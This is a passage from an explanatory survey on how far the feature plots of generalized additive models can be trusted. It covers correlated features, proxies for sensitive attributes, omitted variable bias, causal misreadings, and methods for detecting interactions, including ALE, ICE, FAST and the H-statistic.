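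Their main case study used the California house-price data. They trained a NAM from 60 random starts without the penalty and 60 with it, and measured each feature's importance as the average distance of its curve from the curve's mean. Without the penalty, the importance of correlated features varied widely between starts, so the ranking of features could depend on chance. With the penalty, the importances were much more consistent, but for correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude they tended to form two clusters. This suggests that the model sometimes relied on one feature of the pair and sometimes on the other. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed.

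The curves for the number of households and the population of a district differed most clearly between the unpenalized and penalized models. Without the penalty, the two features made large contributions that mostly cancelled each other out, while with it both contributions were small. Siems and colleagues conclude that these features have naturally low contributions.

The opposing curves may instead reflect how crowded the homes in a district are. The logarithm of households per person is the logarithm of households minus the logarithm of population, so a GAM with these features can represent crowding only through two opposing curves. If crowding affects prices, the cancelling curves contained real information that the penalty removed.

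With the penalty, the typical error (RMSE) rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, which Siems and colleagues consider a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for clearer curves. Linear regression had an error of 0.728 on these data in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, so the penalty erased roughly 40% of what the NAM had gained by using curves. This figure is only a rough guide because the two studies used different test sets. Weaker penalties raised the error less, and on census data the contributions were almost uncorrelated even without a penalty.

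### Does a unique answer have to be the right one?

Zhang and colleagues replied that selecting one set of curves does not make that set informative. When two features are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a plot with one steep line and one flat line hides that swapping the two would have worked equally well. Without the penalty, a reader might at least notice that the curves vary between training runs.

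Their second example has seven features, several of which are functions of the others. The outcome depends directly only on X₁, X₅ and X₆. But X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so a curve for X₃ can predict the outcome almost as well as a curve for X₅. A NAM with the three correct features had an error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 when X₃ replaced X₅. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models are close to the best possible, since random noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.5. But someone reading the second model's plots would conclude that X₃ affects the outcome directly and would never see X₅.

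Zhang and colleagues also show that curves can be uncorrelated without being independent. They used two features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome equal to the smaller of the two minus a tenth of each. As they increased λ, the contributions became less correlated but remained related in a nonlinear way, so it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed. In the absolute-value example of Siems and colleagues, the penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, yet one contribution was still roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing nonlinear dependence too, but that would not solve the problem of arbitrary choice.

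How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. A regularized model may be adequate for automating a decision predictably. For an auditor who wants to learn about the data, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models, such as members of a Rashomon set, and letting them decide which features make sense.

### Sensitive features and their proxies

Correlation also limits what an auditor can achieve by deleting a curve. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. In group B, 80% live in the north of the city, compared with 20% in group A. A linear model trained on both group and district subtracts 0.60 from the score for membership of group B and 0.50 for living in the north. The average score of group B is then lower by 0.60 + 0.50 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.90. The lender has two ways to stop using group membership:

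| Model | Effect of group B | Effect of living in the north | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with both features | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Same model with the group curve deleted | 0 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Retrained without the group feature | 0 | −0.86 | 0.52 |

In the retrained model, part of the effect of group membership moves to the district. The share of applicants from group B is 60 percentage points higher in the north, so the district's effect grows by 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. This supports Caruana's advice to keep a sensitive feature during training and delete its curve afterwards.

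Deletion still leaves a gap of 0.30 because district is a proxy for group, meaning that it carries information about group. Deletion reduces the gap to 0.30 only if training has separated the two effects correctly. A sparse algorithm might have produced the model in the last row even with the group feature available, much as the best-first EBM produced an almost flat race curve, and the gap would then remain 0.52.

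Lawyers and computer scientists call leaving sensitive features out of a model "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because other features encode the same information, either individually, as a first name on a job application reveals gender, or in combination, as a browsing history does. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) argues that leaving sensitive features out can make a model less fair as well as less accurate. The argument is mainly theoretical, and a loss of accuracy does not have to fall on the disadvantaged group. But in the census data of Chang and colleagues, removing the sex feature hurt predictions for women much more than for men.

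Shape-function plots show features one at a time, so a combination of features that acts as a proxy is especially hard to detect on them. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) searched for such combinations by computer. In a model of crime rates in American communities, it found that 58 of the 90 inputs together formed a strong proxy for race, with about a third as much variance as the model's output. Another proxy had a weaker association with race but 14.5 times the variance of the output. This is possible only because other parts of the model cancelled most of that proxy's effect on the output, much as the household and population curves cancelled each other. Deleting a few of these terms could therefore increase the influence of race instead of reducing it.

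Banning every proxy would avoid this, but many proxies are also useful predictors. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that removes the proxy effect of features such as postcodes and credit scores while preserving more accuracy than a ban would. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable is a legal and ethical question. In the lender's case, it depends on whether living in the north is a legitimate reason for a lower score.

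### Variables that the model leaves out

Statisticians call the shift from −0.50 to −0.86 omitted variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive it for additive models in general. Suppose the expected outcome is b + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z), where X is the model's input and Z is a variable that it leaves out. With enough data, a model trained on X alone learns

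f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The second term is the average contribution of Z among cases with the same X. It disappears if Z has no effect of its own or if X carries no information about Z. Otherwise the curve for X includes part of the effect of Z, and the plot doesn't show how much.

Pfeuffer and colleagues apply this to deep networks that make predictions from images. For example, for social reasons, men misuse alcohol more often than women, and a network can infer sex from a brain scan. A network trained to detect alcohol misuse will therefore give a higher score to any male-looking brain, even if the scan shows no sign of misuse.

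Many existing methods try to remove this bias by making the predictions uncorrelated with sex. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the bias remains, and a linear example shows why. The true outcome is X + Z, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A model that omits Z learns 1.5X, so its slope is 50% too steep. Subtracting the part of the prediction that Z can explain leaves 1.5(X − 0.5Z), which is uncorrelated with Z, but the slope on X is still 50% too steep.

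Their own solution is to put Z into the model as an additive term, in four steps:

1. Train the network on part of the data in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, which is a weighted sum of the features the network has learned from the images.
3. On the rest of the data, fit a new last layer together with additive terms for age, sex or other known confounders. A penalty keeps the weights small.
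4. To make a prediction, average the output over the distribution of the confounders, so that the individual's own age or sex has no direct effect.

Swapping the two parts of the data, repeating the steps and averaging the results uses all the cases. For a model without a link function, step 4 is equivalent to deleting the centred curve of Z, so the method follows the same logic as Caruana's advice about sensitive features.

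When the network and the additive terms are trained together, as in a NAM, concurvity can make the split between the image and age effects arbitrary. In a limited sample, a large network can reproduce the effect of age from the images. The total prediction still converges, and the training error doesn't show that the split is arbitrary.

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They treated differences by sex as the signal to detect and resampled the training data to create a misleading association with age. On test data without this association, an ordinary network's AUC fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Adding a control for age recovered most of the loss, but only when the two training stages used separate data.

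The researchers had created the confounding themselves, so they knew what to control for. The method cannot correct for a confounder that nobody recorded, and it corrects only partly for one recorded with errors. In their simulations it also failed when the confounder could be predicted perfectly from the image, as with two identical features. The method does isolate the image's contribution, but a deep network computes that contribution, so there is no curve to read.

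### Why a curve is not a causal effect

A model that includes every confounder still does not have a causal effect on every plot. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes a mistake that Westreich and Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, after the place where medical papers often list the coefficients of a regression. The mistake is to read each coefficient as the effect of its variable. Each one is an association with all the other variables held fixed, and whether it makes sense to hold a variable fixed depends on its causal role:

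- A confounder affects both the feature of interest and the outcome. The model should hold it fixed.
- A mediator lies on the path from the feature to the outcome. If obesity raises blood pressure and blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke, a model with both features shows only the part of obesity's effect that does not pass through blood pressure.
- A collider is a result of two other variables. Holding it fixed can create an association between them that does not otherwise exist.

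The same variable can be a confounder for one feature and a mediator for another, but a single model has to hold it fixed for both. In the stroke example, obesity is a confounder for blood pressure, so the model should include it when estimating the blood-pressure curve, but blood pressure should be left out when estimating the total effect of obesity. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. A GAM has the same limitation, and its plots may make this easier to overlook because they present all the features in the same format.

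*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) gives an example in which the causal structure was specified in advance. Several transparent models of energy use gave considerable weight to the number of personnel, which was correlated with size but had no causal link to energy use. A manager who read the plots causally might have expected to save energy by reducing staff. When the models were restricted to a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, they no longer used personnel, and the GAM's other curves changed shape. The graph has to come from knowledge outside the model, and if it is wrong, the new curves will be wrong too.

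### What an auditor can check

Concurvity itself is measurable. The mgcv package, a standard program for spline GAMs, has a function for this, which R Documentation's *GAM concurvity measures* describes. It splits each curve f into a part g that the other terms could reproduce and a remainder that they could not. It then reports the size of g relative to f, squared, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the data cannot identify the curve at all). There are three versions:

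- "Observed" uses the curve that the model actually learned, and can be too optimistic.
- "Worst" uses whichever possible curve for that feature would overlap the most, and is pessimistic.
- "Estimate" compares the whole family of possible curves with what the other terms can reproduce. It avoids both problems but is harder to interpret.

For two features with straight-line effects, "worst" is the square of their correlation. A value of 0.90 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, and the variance of each estimated slope is ten times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

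Wood, in *Checking & Selecting GAMs*, applies the function to a model of mackerel eggs counted at sea:

| Term | Worst | Observed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Depth of the seabed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Salinity | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature at 20 metres | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Depth, salinity and temperature all vary from place to place, so the location term can reproduce most of what they contribute. An auditor should not conclude from this model that salinity matters and temperature does not, or the reverse. Wood also warns that the usual confidence intervals and p-values become less reliable in this situation, because they treat the smoothness of each curve as known. He suggests forcing the location term to be smoother, which leaves more of the pattern to the other features. That makes the curves more stable, but the analyst is then choosing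 which terms to credit with the shared pattern.

By default, the function compares each term with all the others together. It can also compare terms in pairs, which shows which ones overlap but can miss a term that only a combination of others reproduces.

Siems and colleagues knew of no neural GAM software with such a function when they published in 2023. An auditor of a NAM or an EBM can list each feature's contribution for every case and calculate the correlations between these contributions. Strong negative correlations deserve particular attention because they suggest curves that cancel each other out. Since correlations miss nonlinear relationships, it also helps to train a flexible model to predict each feature from the rest. If the model predicts a feature almost perfectly, that feature's curve is poorly determined.

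Refitting the model with different random starts, penalties and, if possible, algorithms tests the curves more directly. If two curves change between refits, the auditor can add their values for each case and check whether the sum stays the same. If it does, the combined contribution is trustworthy even though the separate curves are not.

The auditor can also drop features and retrain. When concurvity is high, Miller, in *Visualise concurvity between terms in a GAM*, recommends removing one of the overlapping features and checking whether the model still selects the same terms. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) uses the same approach to look for sources of unfairness in American mortgage data, removing each feature in turn, retraining, and measuring the difference in treatment between protected groups. In all four types of model, removing the purpose of the loan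 improved fairness the most. With gradient boosting, the fairness score rose from 0.657 to 0.670. But removing loan purpose was also costly. Removing the sex of the co-applicant made little difference to either fairness or cost.

Removing features one at a time can falsely reassure auditors when several features carry the same information. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, dropping either one changes neither accuracy nor fairness, because the retrained model uses the other. Both would appear irrelevant, although dropping them together could change the model completely. Auditors therefore also need to drop overlapping features as a group, and the concurvity measures can help identify these groups.

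## What do one-feature plots miss when features interact?

A GAM cannot represent an interaction, so its plots leave out any interaction in the data. The plots still describe the model exactly, because the model doesn't use the interaction either. A random forest or an ordinary neural network can use interactions, so plots that show one feature at a time can misdescribe the model itself. The same flat line may be wrong about the data in both cases, but a GAM's flat line is correct about the model, while a forest's may not be.

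### Fitting curves to a product

The simplest interaction is a product. Suppose the outcome is y = x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit raises y by 2 when x₂ is 2, but lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −2. A one-feature plot has a single curve for x₁, so it can't show both effects.

The additive model with the smallest squared error follows from a short calculation:

1. At every value of x₁, the errors of the best model must average zero, because otherwise moving the curve at that value would improve the fit. The same holds for x₂.
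2. Among cases with a given x₁, x₂ averages r·x₁, so y averages r·x₁². Over all cases, y averages r, which is the intercept.
3. The features play identical roles, so try the same curve for both, a(x² − 1), which averages zero. Among cases with a given x₁, the curve for x₂ averages a·r²(x₁² − 1).
4. Step 1 then requires a(x₁² − 1) + a·r²(x₁² − 1) = r(x₁² − 1), which gives a = r / (1 + r²).

The best additive fit is therefore

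r + a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1), with a = r / (1 + r²)

The variance of y is 1 + r², and the fit has a variance of 4r² / (1 + r²), so it explains a share of 4r² / (1 + r²)². Because the fit depends only on the squares of the features, it makes the same prediction at (2, 2), where y is 4, and at (2, −2), where y is −4:

| Correlation r | Curvature a | Variance explained | Prediction at (2, 2) and (2, −2) |
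|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 30% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 64% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 95% | 3.7 |
| −0.8 | −0.49 | 95% | −3.7 |

When the features are uncorrelated, both curves are flat and the model explains none of the variance, even though the two features together completely determine the outcome. At a correlation of 0.8, both curves are U-shaped and the model explains 95% of the variance, but at (2, −2) it predicts 3.7 when the true value is −4. An auditor would probably trust these curves and wrongly conclude that extreme values of x₁ go with a high outcome whatever the value of x₂.

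The fit is good because x₁x₂ equals ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)². When the features are strongly correlated, the last term is usually small, and the other two are additive. The model fails where the features differ. A case at (2, −2) would be extremely rare at this correlation, so a test set would not contain one. But at (1, −0.5), which is not so unusual, the model predicts 0.43 and the true value is −0.5. In about 20% of cases, y is negative because the features have opposite signs, but the model never predicts below −0.18.

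The table also shows that the curves depend on how the features are correlated in the training data. The rule y = x₁x₂ is the same in every row, yet its curves can be U-shaped, flat or upside-down. If a model trained at a correlation of 0.8 were used on people whose features were uncorrelated, its squared error would be 2.6 times the variance of the outcome, which is much worse than predicting the average for everyone.

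### What counts as an interaction?

A GAM can sometimes capture most of the variation in a product of two features. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe. By this definition, the size of an interaction depends on the distribution of the data. They consider y = x₁x₂ with two independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best curves are now rising straight lines, which together explain 6/7 (86%) of the variance. The same product was pure interaction when the features were centred on zero.

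The definition can also reverse what a formula seems to show. In one of their examples, min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as sloping downward. But the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the function equals 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|, and a GAM fitted to it will have rising curves. These curves are correct, because most of the "interaction" in the original formula was additive.

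Whether features interact also depends on the link function. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the interaction in a product of positive numbers disappears when one models the logarithm of the outcome, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. An auditor who suspects a missing interaction therefore has to look for it on the scale where the model adds its curves, which is usually log-odds when the model predicts a probability.

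### Plotting a model that is not additive

The most common one-feature plot for other kinds of model is the partial dependence plot. To find its height at age 80, a program sets every person's age to 80, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how this average can hide a strong effect. They generated 1,000 cases with three independent features between −1 and 1. The outcome had a slope of +5 in x₂ when x₃ was at least zero and a slope of −5 when x₃ was negative. It also included a tiny effect of x₁ and noise. They trained boosted trees that could learn the interaction. The partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat because the rising and falling effects cancelled out.

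The best GAM for these data would also have a flat curve for x₂, and it would explain only about 0.1% of the variance in the outcome, while the true formula explains 89%. The curve would describe the GAM exactly, and an auditor could tell from the low accuracy that the model was poor. The boosted trees predict well, so she would have no warning that their flat partial dependence plot describes them poorly.

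Goldstein and colleagues draw a separate line for each case instead of the average, and call these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. If the model is additive, the lines are parallel. The lines for x₂ formed an X. According to *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), ICE curves can show that a feature interacts with other features, but not which ones. To address this, Goldstein and colleagues colour the lines by the value of a second feature.

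They applied the method to a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between the treatments, but for individual patients the model predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale, almost 20% of the range observed. It generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. No patient received both treatments, so one end of every line is a guess, and confirming this finding would require a new trial.

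Correlated features cause a further problem. Setting every person's age to 80 while leaving everything else alone creates combinations that may not exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of these combinations. At each value of a feature, the program uses only cases near that value to measure how much a small change in the feature changes the prediction, then adds up these changes in the prediction.

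The product model shows how much the choice of plot can matter. Suppose a network has learned f = x₁x₂ perfectly from features with a correlation of 0.8. Working out each kind of plot from its definition gives:

| How to make the curve for x₁ | Curve | Share of the model's variance that the curves reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Vary x₁ and hold x₂ at its average | Flat | 0% |
| Partial dependence | Flat | 0% |
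| ALE | 0.40x₁² | 92% |
| Average prediction among cases with that x₁ | 0.80x₁² | 56% |
| Best additive fit | 0.49x₁² | 95% |

The last column adds the centred curves for x₁ and x₂ and compares the sum with the network's output. Because the features overlap, the average prediction counts part of the pattern twice and does worse than ALE. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) makes the general point that such averages do not separate individual effects from interactions when the features are dependent.

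The network does not compute any of these curves. In a GAM, by contrast, ALE, partial dependence and varying one feature while holding the others fixed all give the shape function itself, up to a vertical shift. This is an advantage of additive models, because the reader does not have to choose between methods that disagree.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned the last column of the table into a general test. They read each feature's value off its curve, added these values, and measured how well the sum matched the model's predictions on new data. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, partial dependence plots accounted for about 70% of the variance in the predictions and ALE plots for about 71%. When they rescaled each curve to improve the fit, both figures rose to about 81%.

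They also prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of any model. Whatever the sum misses must then be interaction, which no other set of one-feature curves could recover. This guarantee fails when the features are dependent, as the flat curves in the table show.

Stretching the curves therefore provides a rough check. In simulations with independent features, it changed the scores of three of the four model types by less than half a percent. At a correlation of 0.85, it improved the score by 59% for neural networks and 4% for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that smooth models such as neural networks make more extreme predictions for feature combinations outside the data, though they did not test this.

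### A four-point test for additivity

Di Cecco, whose comparison of fitting methods appeared earlier, also devised a direct measure of how far a function is from being additive. It takes two cases, exchanges their values of one feature, and compares the model's outputs before and after. For cases x and z and a feature i, the quadrilateral residual is

Q = f(x) + f(z) − f(x with z's value of i) − f(z with x's value of i)

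For example, suppose a hospital model gives a score of 1.5 to an 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 180, and 0 to a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 120. If we swap their ages, the 50-year-old with a pressure of 180 scores 0.4 and the 80-year-old with a pressure of 120 scores 0.6. Raising blood pressure from 120 to 180 therefore adds 0.9 to the score at age 80 but only 0.4 at age 50. The residual Q is the difference between these effects, 1.5 + 0 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5.

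If a function is additive, Q is always zero, because the same contributions appear before and after the exchange. Di Cecco also proves the converse. Any case can be changed into a chosen reference case one feature at a time. If Q is zero for every pair of cases and every feature, each step changes the output by an amount that depends only on the feature being changed. The original output is therefore the reference output plus one such amount per feature, which is the equation of a GAM. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible and that Q is zero for all of them, so finding that Q is zero on a sample of cases is evidence of additivity but doesn't prove it.

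Q can detect interactions in networks with ReLU units, which consist of flat pieces joined at creases, because the four points of the quadrilateral can lie on different pieces. A more obvious test, using derivatives to check whether the slope in one feature changes as another feature changes, would miss the interaction almost everywhere, however strong it was, because the slopes are constant within each piece.

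Because Q needs only four evaluations of the network, it can also serve as a penalty during training. The training objective becomes the squared prediction error plus λ times the average of Q² over random pairs of cases and a random selection of features. A λ of zero leaves the network unrestricted, and a large λ makes it almost additive. Di Cecco tried nine values on the California house-price data, using a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Five of them were:

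| λ | Average Q² | Test error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by 2%. Di Cecco concludes that most of the network's interactions were redundant, because a nearly additive function could predict almost as well.

The 91% drop is in squared residuals. The typical residual fell by less, 71%, from about 0.92 to 0.27. Prices in this dataset are in units of $100,000, so exchanging one feature between two districts still produced a typical mismatch of about $27,000. The unrestricted network was also small and not very accurate. A larger, more accurate one with two hidden layers had an error of 0.282, which rose by 16%, to 0.328, with a λ of 1, so it evidently made more use of interactions.

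Correlation may also explain part of the result. The exchanges can produce impossible cases. For example, combining the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco gives a place in the Pacific Ocean. A network's behaviour there affects Q but not the network's accuracy. In the product example with a correlation of 0.8, replacing x₁x₂ with its best additive fit would bring Q to zero everywhere and lose only 5% of the variance, even though the interaction was the entire rule. The data can therefore contain an interaction even when removing it from the model loses little accuracy.

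### When one-feature slices settle down

Di Cecco used the same series of networks to show when a one-feature plot becomes meaningful. For each value of λ, he plotted slices, which vary one feature while holding all the others at their averages. The slices for median income and house age barely changed as λ rose, so these effects were close to additive even in the unpenalized network. The slices for latitude and longitude were most irregular without a penalty and kept changing shape until λ reached about 10.

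When features interact, the shape of a slice for one feature can depend on the values at which the others are held. For f = x₁x₂, the slice for x₁ is flat if x₂ is held at 0, rises if x₂ is held at 1, and falls if x₂ is held at −1. The slices all have the same shape only when there is no interaction. Di Cecco suggests that anyone who plots an ordinary network this way draw slices at several settings of the other features and check whether they match.

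The measurements also show that the penalty can greatly reduce even a large interaction. In one training run with a larger network, latitude and longitude had the largest average Q² before the penalty took effect, about 0.9 each, and the penalty reduced both more than a thousandfold. Average occupancy had the smallest, 0.011, but fell only sixfold. Over twenty runs on four datasets, the correlation between feature rankings before and after the penalty took effect averaged 0.25, and in single runs it ranged from −0.26 to 0.81.

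Di Cecco infers that the geographic interaction was easy to remove. But he also attributes most of additive models' accuracy loss on these data to the joint effect of latitude and longitude. Both can be true if the penalty removed an interaction that was needed for accuracy. So how easily an interaction shrinks during training is a poor guide to whether it is real.

One author ran all these experiments, and the series with different penalties used one dataset and three training runs per setting. His wider comparisons covered nine datasets, none with more than 13 features. On the smaller ones, additivity often did not reduce accuracy. With data on about 1,600 red wines, a λ of 3 lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454, presumably because the unrestricted network had been fitting interactions that were only noise. He warns against choosing λ by accuracy alone, because on the house-price data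 an automatic search picked a value of about 0.06 and recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving up additivity.

### How missing interactions make curves jagged

Forcing a model to be additive can also make its curves harder to read. Di Cecco argues that when a model cannot represent an interaction, some of the interaction's complexity ends up in the curves.

For example, let x₁ run from 0 to 10, and let x₂ be +1 when x₁ is between 0 and 1, −1 when it is between 1 and 2, and so on. The outcome is again y = x₁x₂, a simple rule in which x₂ decides whether x₁ raises or lowers the outcome. A GAM can fit these data perfectly without x₂. Its curve for x₁ follows y = x₁ for one unit, drops to y = −x₁ for the next, and keeps alternating. The plot is exact, but a reader will see nine sudden reversals in the effect of x₁ and no effect of x₂.

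A milder example is the NAM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on California house prices, whose longitude curve jumps at San Francisco and again at Los Angeles. Longitude alone has no such effect on prices. Redding, 300 kilometres north of San Francisco, has almost the same longitude but is much cheaper. The model has to add the same amount for longitude in both cities, so the latitude curve has to account for the difference in price.

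Di Cecco supports his argument with a theorem by Kolmogorov, who proved in 1957 that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. These one-variable functions are extremely irregular, so a model isn't readable just because all its parts are functions of one variable. The comparison with GAMs is loose, because Kolmogorov's construction applies further functions to the sums and a GAM does not. Interactions also don't always produce jagged curves. For example, the curves for the product of two normal features are smooth parabolas. If the features are independent, each curve is an average over the other features, and averaging tends to smooth out irregularities. Jagged curves arise mainly when features depend on each other in complicated ways.

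Di Cecco's alternative is a network with smooth slices and a small, measured amount of interaction. He thinks it may be easier to interpret than an exact GAM with wild curves. This may be a good trade for understanding the data, but an auditor who needs to reproduce individual predictions by hand could no longer do so, because the slices don't add up to the score.

### How to find a missing interaction

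Testing the GAM itself for interactions is pointless because its quadrilateral residual is always zero. To find interactions the GAM missed, an auditor needs the data and usually a second model.

The simplest test for interactions is to train an unrestricted model on the same data and compare accuracy on new cases. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, a spline GAM had an average AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the unrestricted models. Using the same algorithm with and without interactions, such as boosted trees with several splits and with one, helps because the gap could otherwise come from better curves. Finding no gap is weaker evidence. At a correlation of 0.8, a GAM misses only 5% of the variance in the product rule, and noise could easily hide that.

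Overall accuracy can also hide an interaction that matters to a small group. In the reoffending model of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, fitting separate curves for men and women barely changed the AUC, yet the seriousness of the charge was almost twice as important for women. Comparing the GAM's errors across groups, or across combinations of two groups, is a better way to catch such interactions.

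Another way to detect an interaction is to plot the GAM's residuals against two features together. Residual plots against one feature at a time are flat however strong the interaction, because the errors of the best additive fit average zero at every value of every feature. In the product example with a correlation of 0.8, the model's prediction is too low by 0.2 at (1, 1) and too high by 1.8 at (1, −1).

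FAST, the standard screening method for EBMs, automates this search. For every pair of features, it fits a simple function of the two to the residuals, then ranks the pairs by how much the error falls. It can find only pairwise interactions, so it would miss an outcome that depends on the product of three independent features centred on zero, because no two of them help predict the outcome without the third.

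*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions in a stronger model instead. Its method, TabDistill, fits a tabular foundation model to the data. For each case, it hides different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and works out which groups of up to three features act together. It then selects the groups that appear most often.

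Jia and colleagues added the selected interactions to an EBM and compared nine selection methods on 79 small datasets. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 on regression tasks and 3.1 on classification tasks, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks do not show how much accuracy improved, and all the datasets had fewer than 2,000 cases and 10 features. The choice of interactions was also somewhat unstable. When the search used 400 cases instead of 500, TabDistill kept 75% of its selected interactions and FAST kept 60%.

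An older measure is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It takes the partial dependence of an unrestricted model on two features together, subtracts the partial dependence on each one alone, and compares the size of the remainder with the size of the joint effect. A value of 0 means the joint effect is the sum of the two separate effects.

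High values of the H-statistic are difficult to interpret. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns that the statistic can be large for two irrelevant features, because it then divides one tiny number by another, and that it is unreliable when features are highly correlated. There is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, and according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), the value can exceed 1. In a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the two pairs of features that the H-statistic ranked highest had no effect on the outcome, and the statistic did not identify the only pair that interacted.

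One remedy is to find out what the measure looks like when there is no interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes software that calculates the H-statistic repeatedly for models trained on artificial data without interactions. The value from the real data should clearly exceed these. Goldstein and colleagues apply the same idea to ICE plots, in the manner of a police line-up:

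1. Fit a model in which the feature of interest has its own separate curve, so that it cannot interact with the others.
2. Create an artificial dataset by adding randomly rearranged errors to this model's predictions.
3. Train the original algorithm on the artificial data and draw its ICE plot. Any interaction in this plot is spurious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.

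If there is no real interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot out of the line-up. In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify, which supports an interaction between the treatment and some other feature. In a model of white wine quality, the ICE plot for acidity had seemed to show a clear interaction with alcohol content, but in the line-up it was hard to tell from one of the artificial plots, so the evidence for that interaction was much weaker.

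## Do plots stay readable and unique when pairwise terms are added?

The plots of a GA2M still describe the model exactly, because each pairwise term is a table of numbers that readers can look up and add to the values from the curves. But the plots are no longer unique, even when the features are unrelated. Different sets of curves and heat maps can describe the same model and suggest opposite conclusions. A procedure called purification selects one of these sets, and the result depends on how common each combination of feature values is. Readers also have to combine several plots to see the full effect of a feature that belongs to a pair.

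### How a GA2M chooses its pairs

K features form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The pneumonia data has 46 features and therefore 1,035 pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues kept 10. They chose this number by cross-validation, testing each option on parts of the training data the model had not seen. Their readmission model used about 500 of 7.8 million possible pairs.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced this kind of model. Ideally, they would have added the best pair, refitted the whole model and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. That takes too long with many features, so they use a shortcut:

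1. Fit the best model that has only curves, and freeze the curves.
2. Calculate the residuals.
3. For each pair, cut the range of both features in two. This sorts the cases into four groups, and the average residual of each group serves as a crude prediction. Try every combination of cuts and record the lowest squared error.
4. Rank the pairs by this error and keep the best ones.
5. Fit a detailed function of each chosen pair to the residuals, using many small trees.

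Steps 3 and 4 are FAST, the screening method from the previous section. It is quick because running totals give the sum of the residuals in each group for any choice of cuts, so the program does not have to reread the data for each one. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and 11 interacting pairs, FAST took about 10 seconds, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of those pairs first but placed a pair that does not interact above the eleventh.

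FAST needs a lot of data when there are many features. With 100 features, it needed about a million cases for the average precision of its ranking to exceed 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one.

Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₃ is strongly correlated with x₂, then x₁ and x₃ will seem to interact too. Lou and colleagues argue that a few false pairs do little harm, because their contributions shrink once the model fits all the chosen pairs together. They show this for one simulated function, in which the feature in the role of x₃ had no effect of its own. On real data, a heat map is weaker evidence that the interaction is between the two plotted features rather than others correlated with them.

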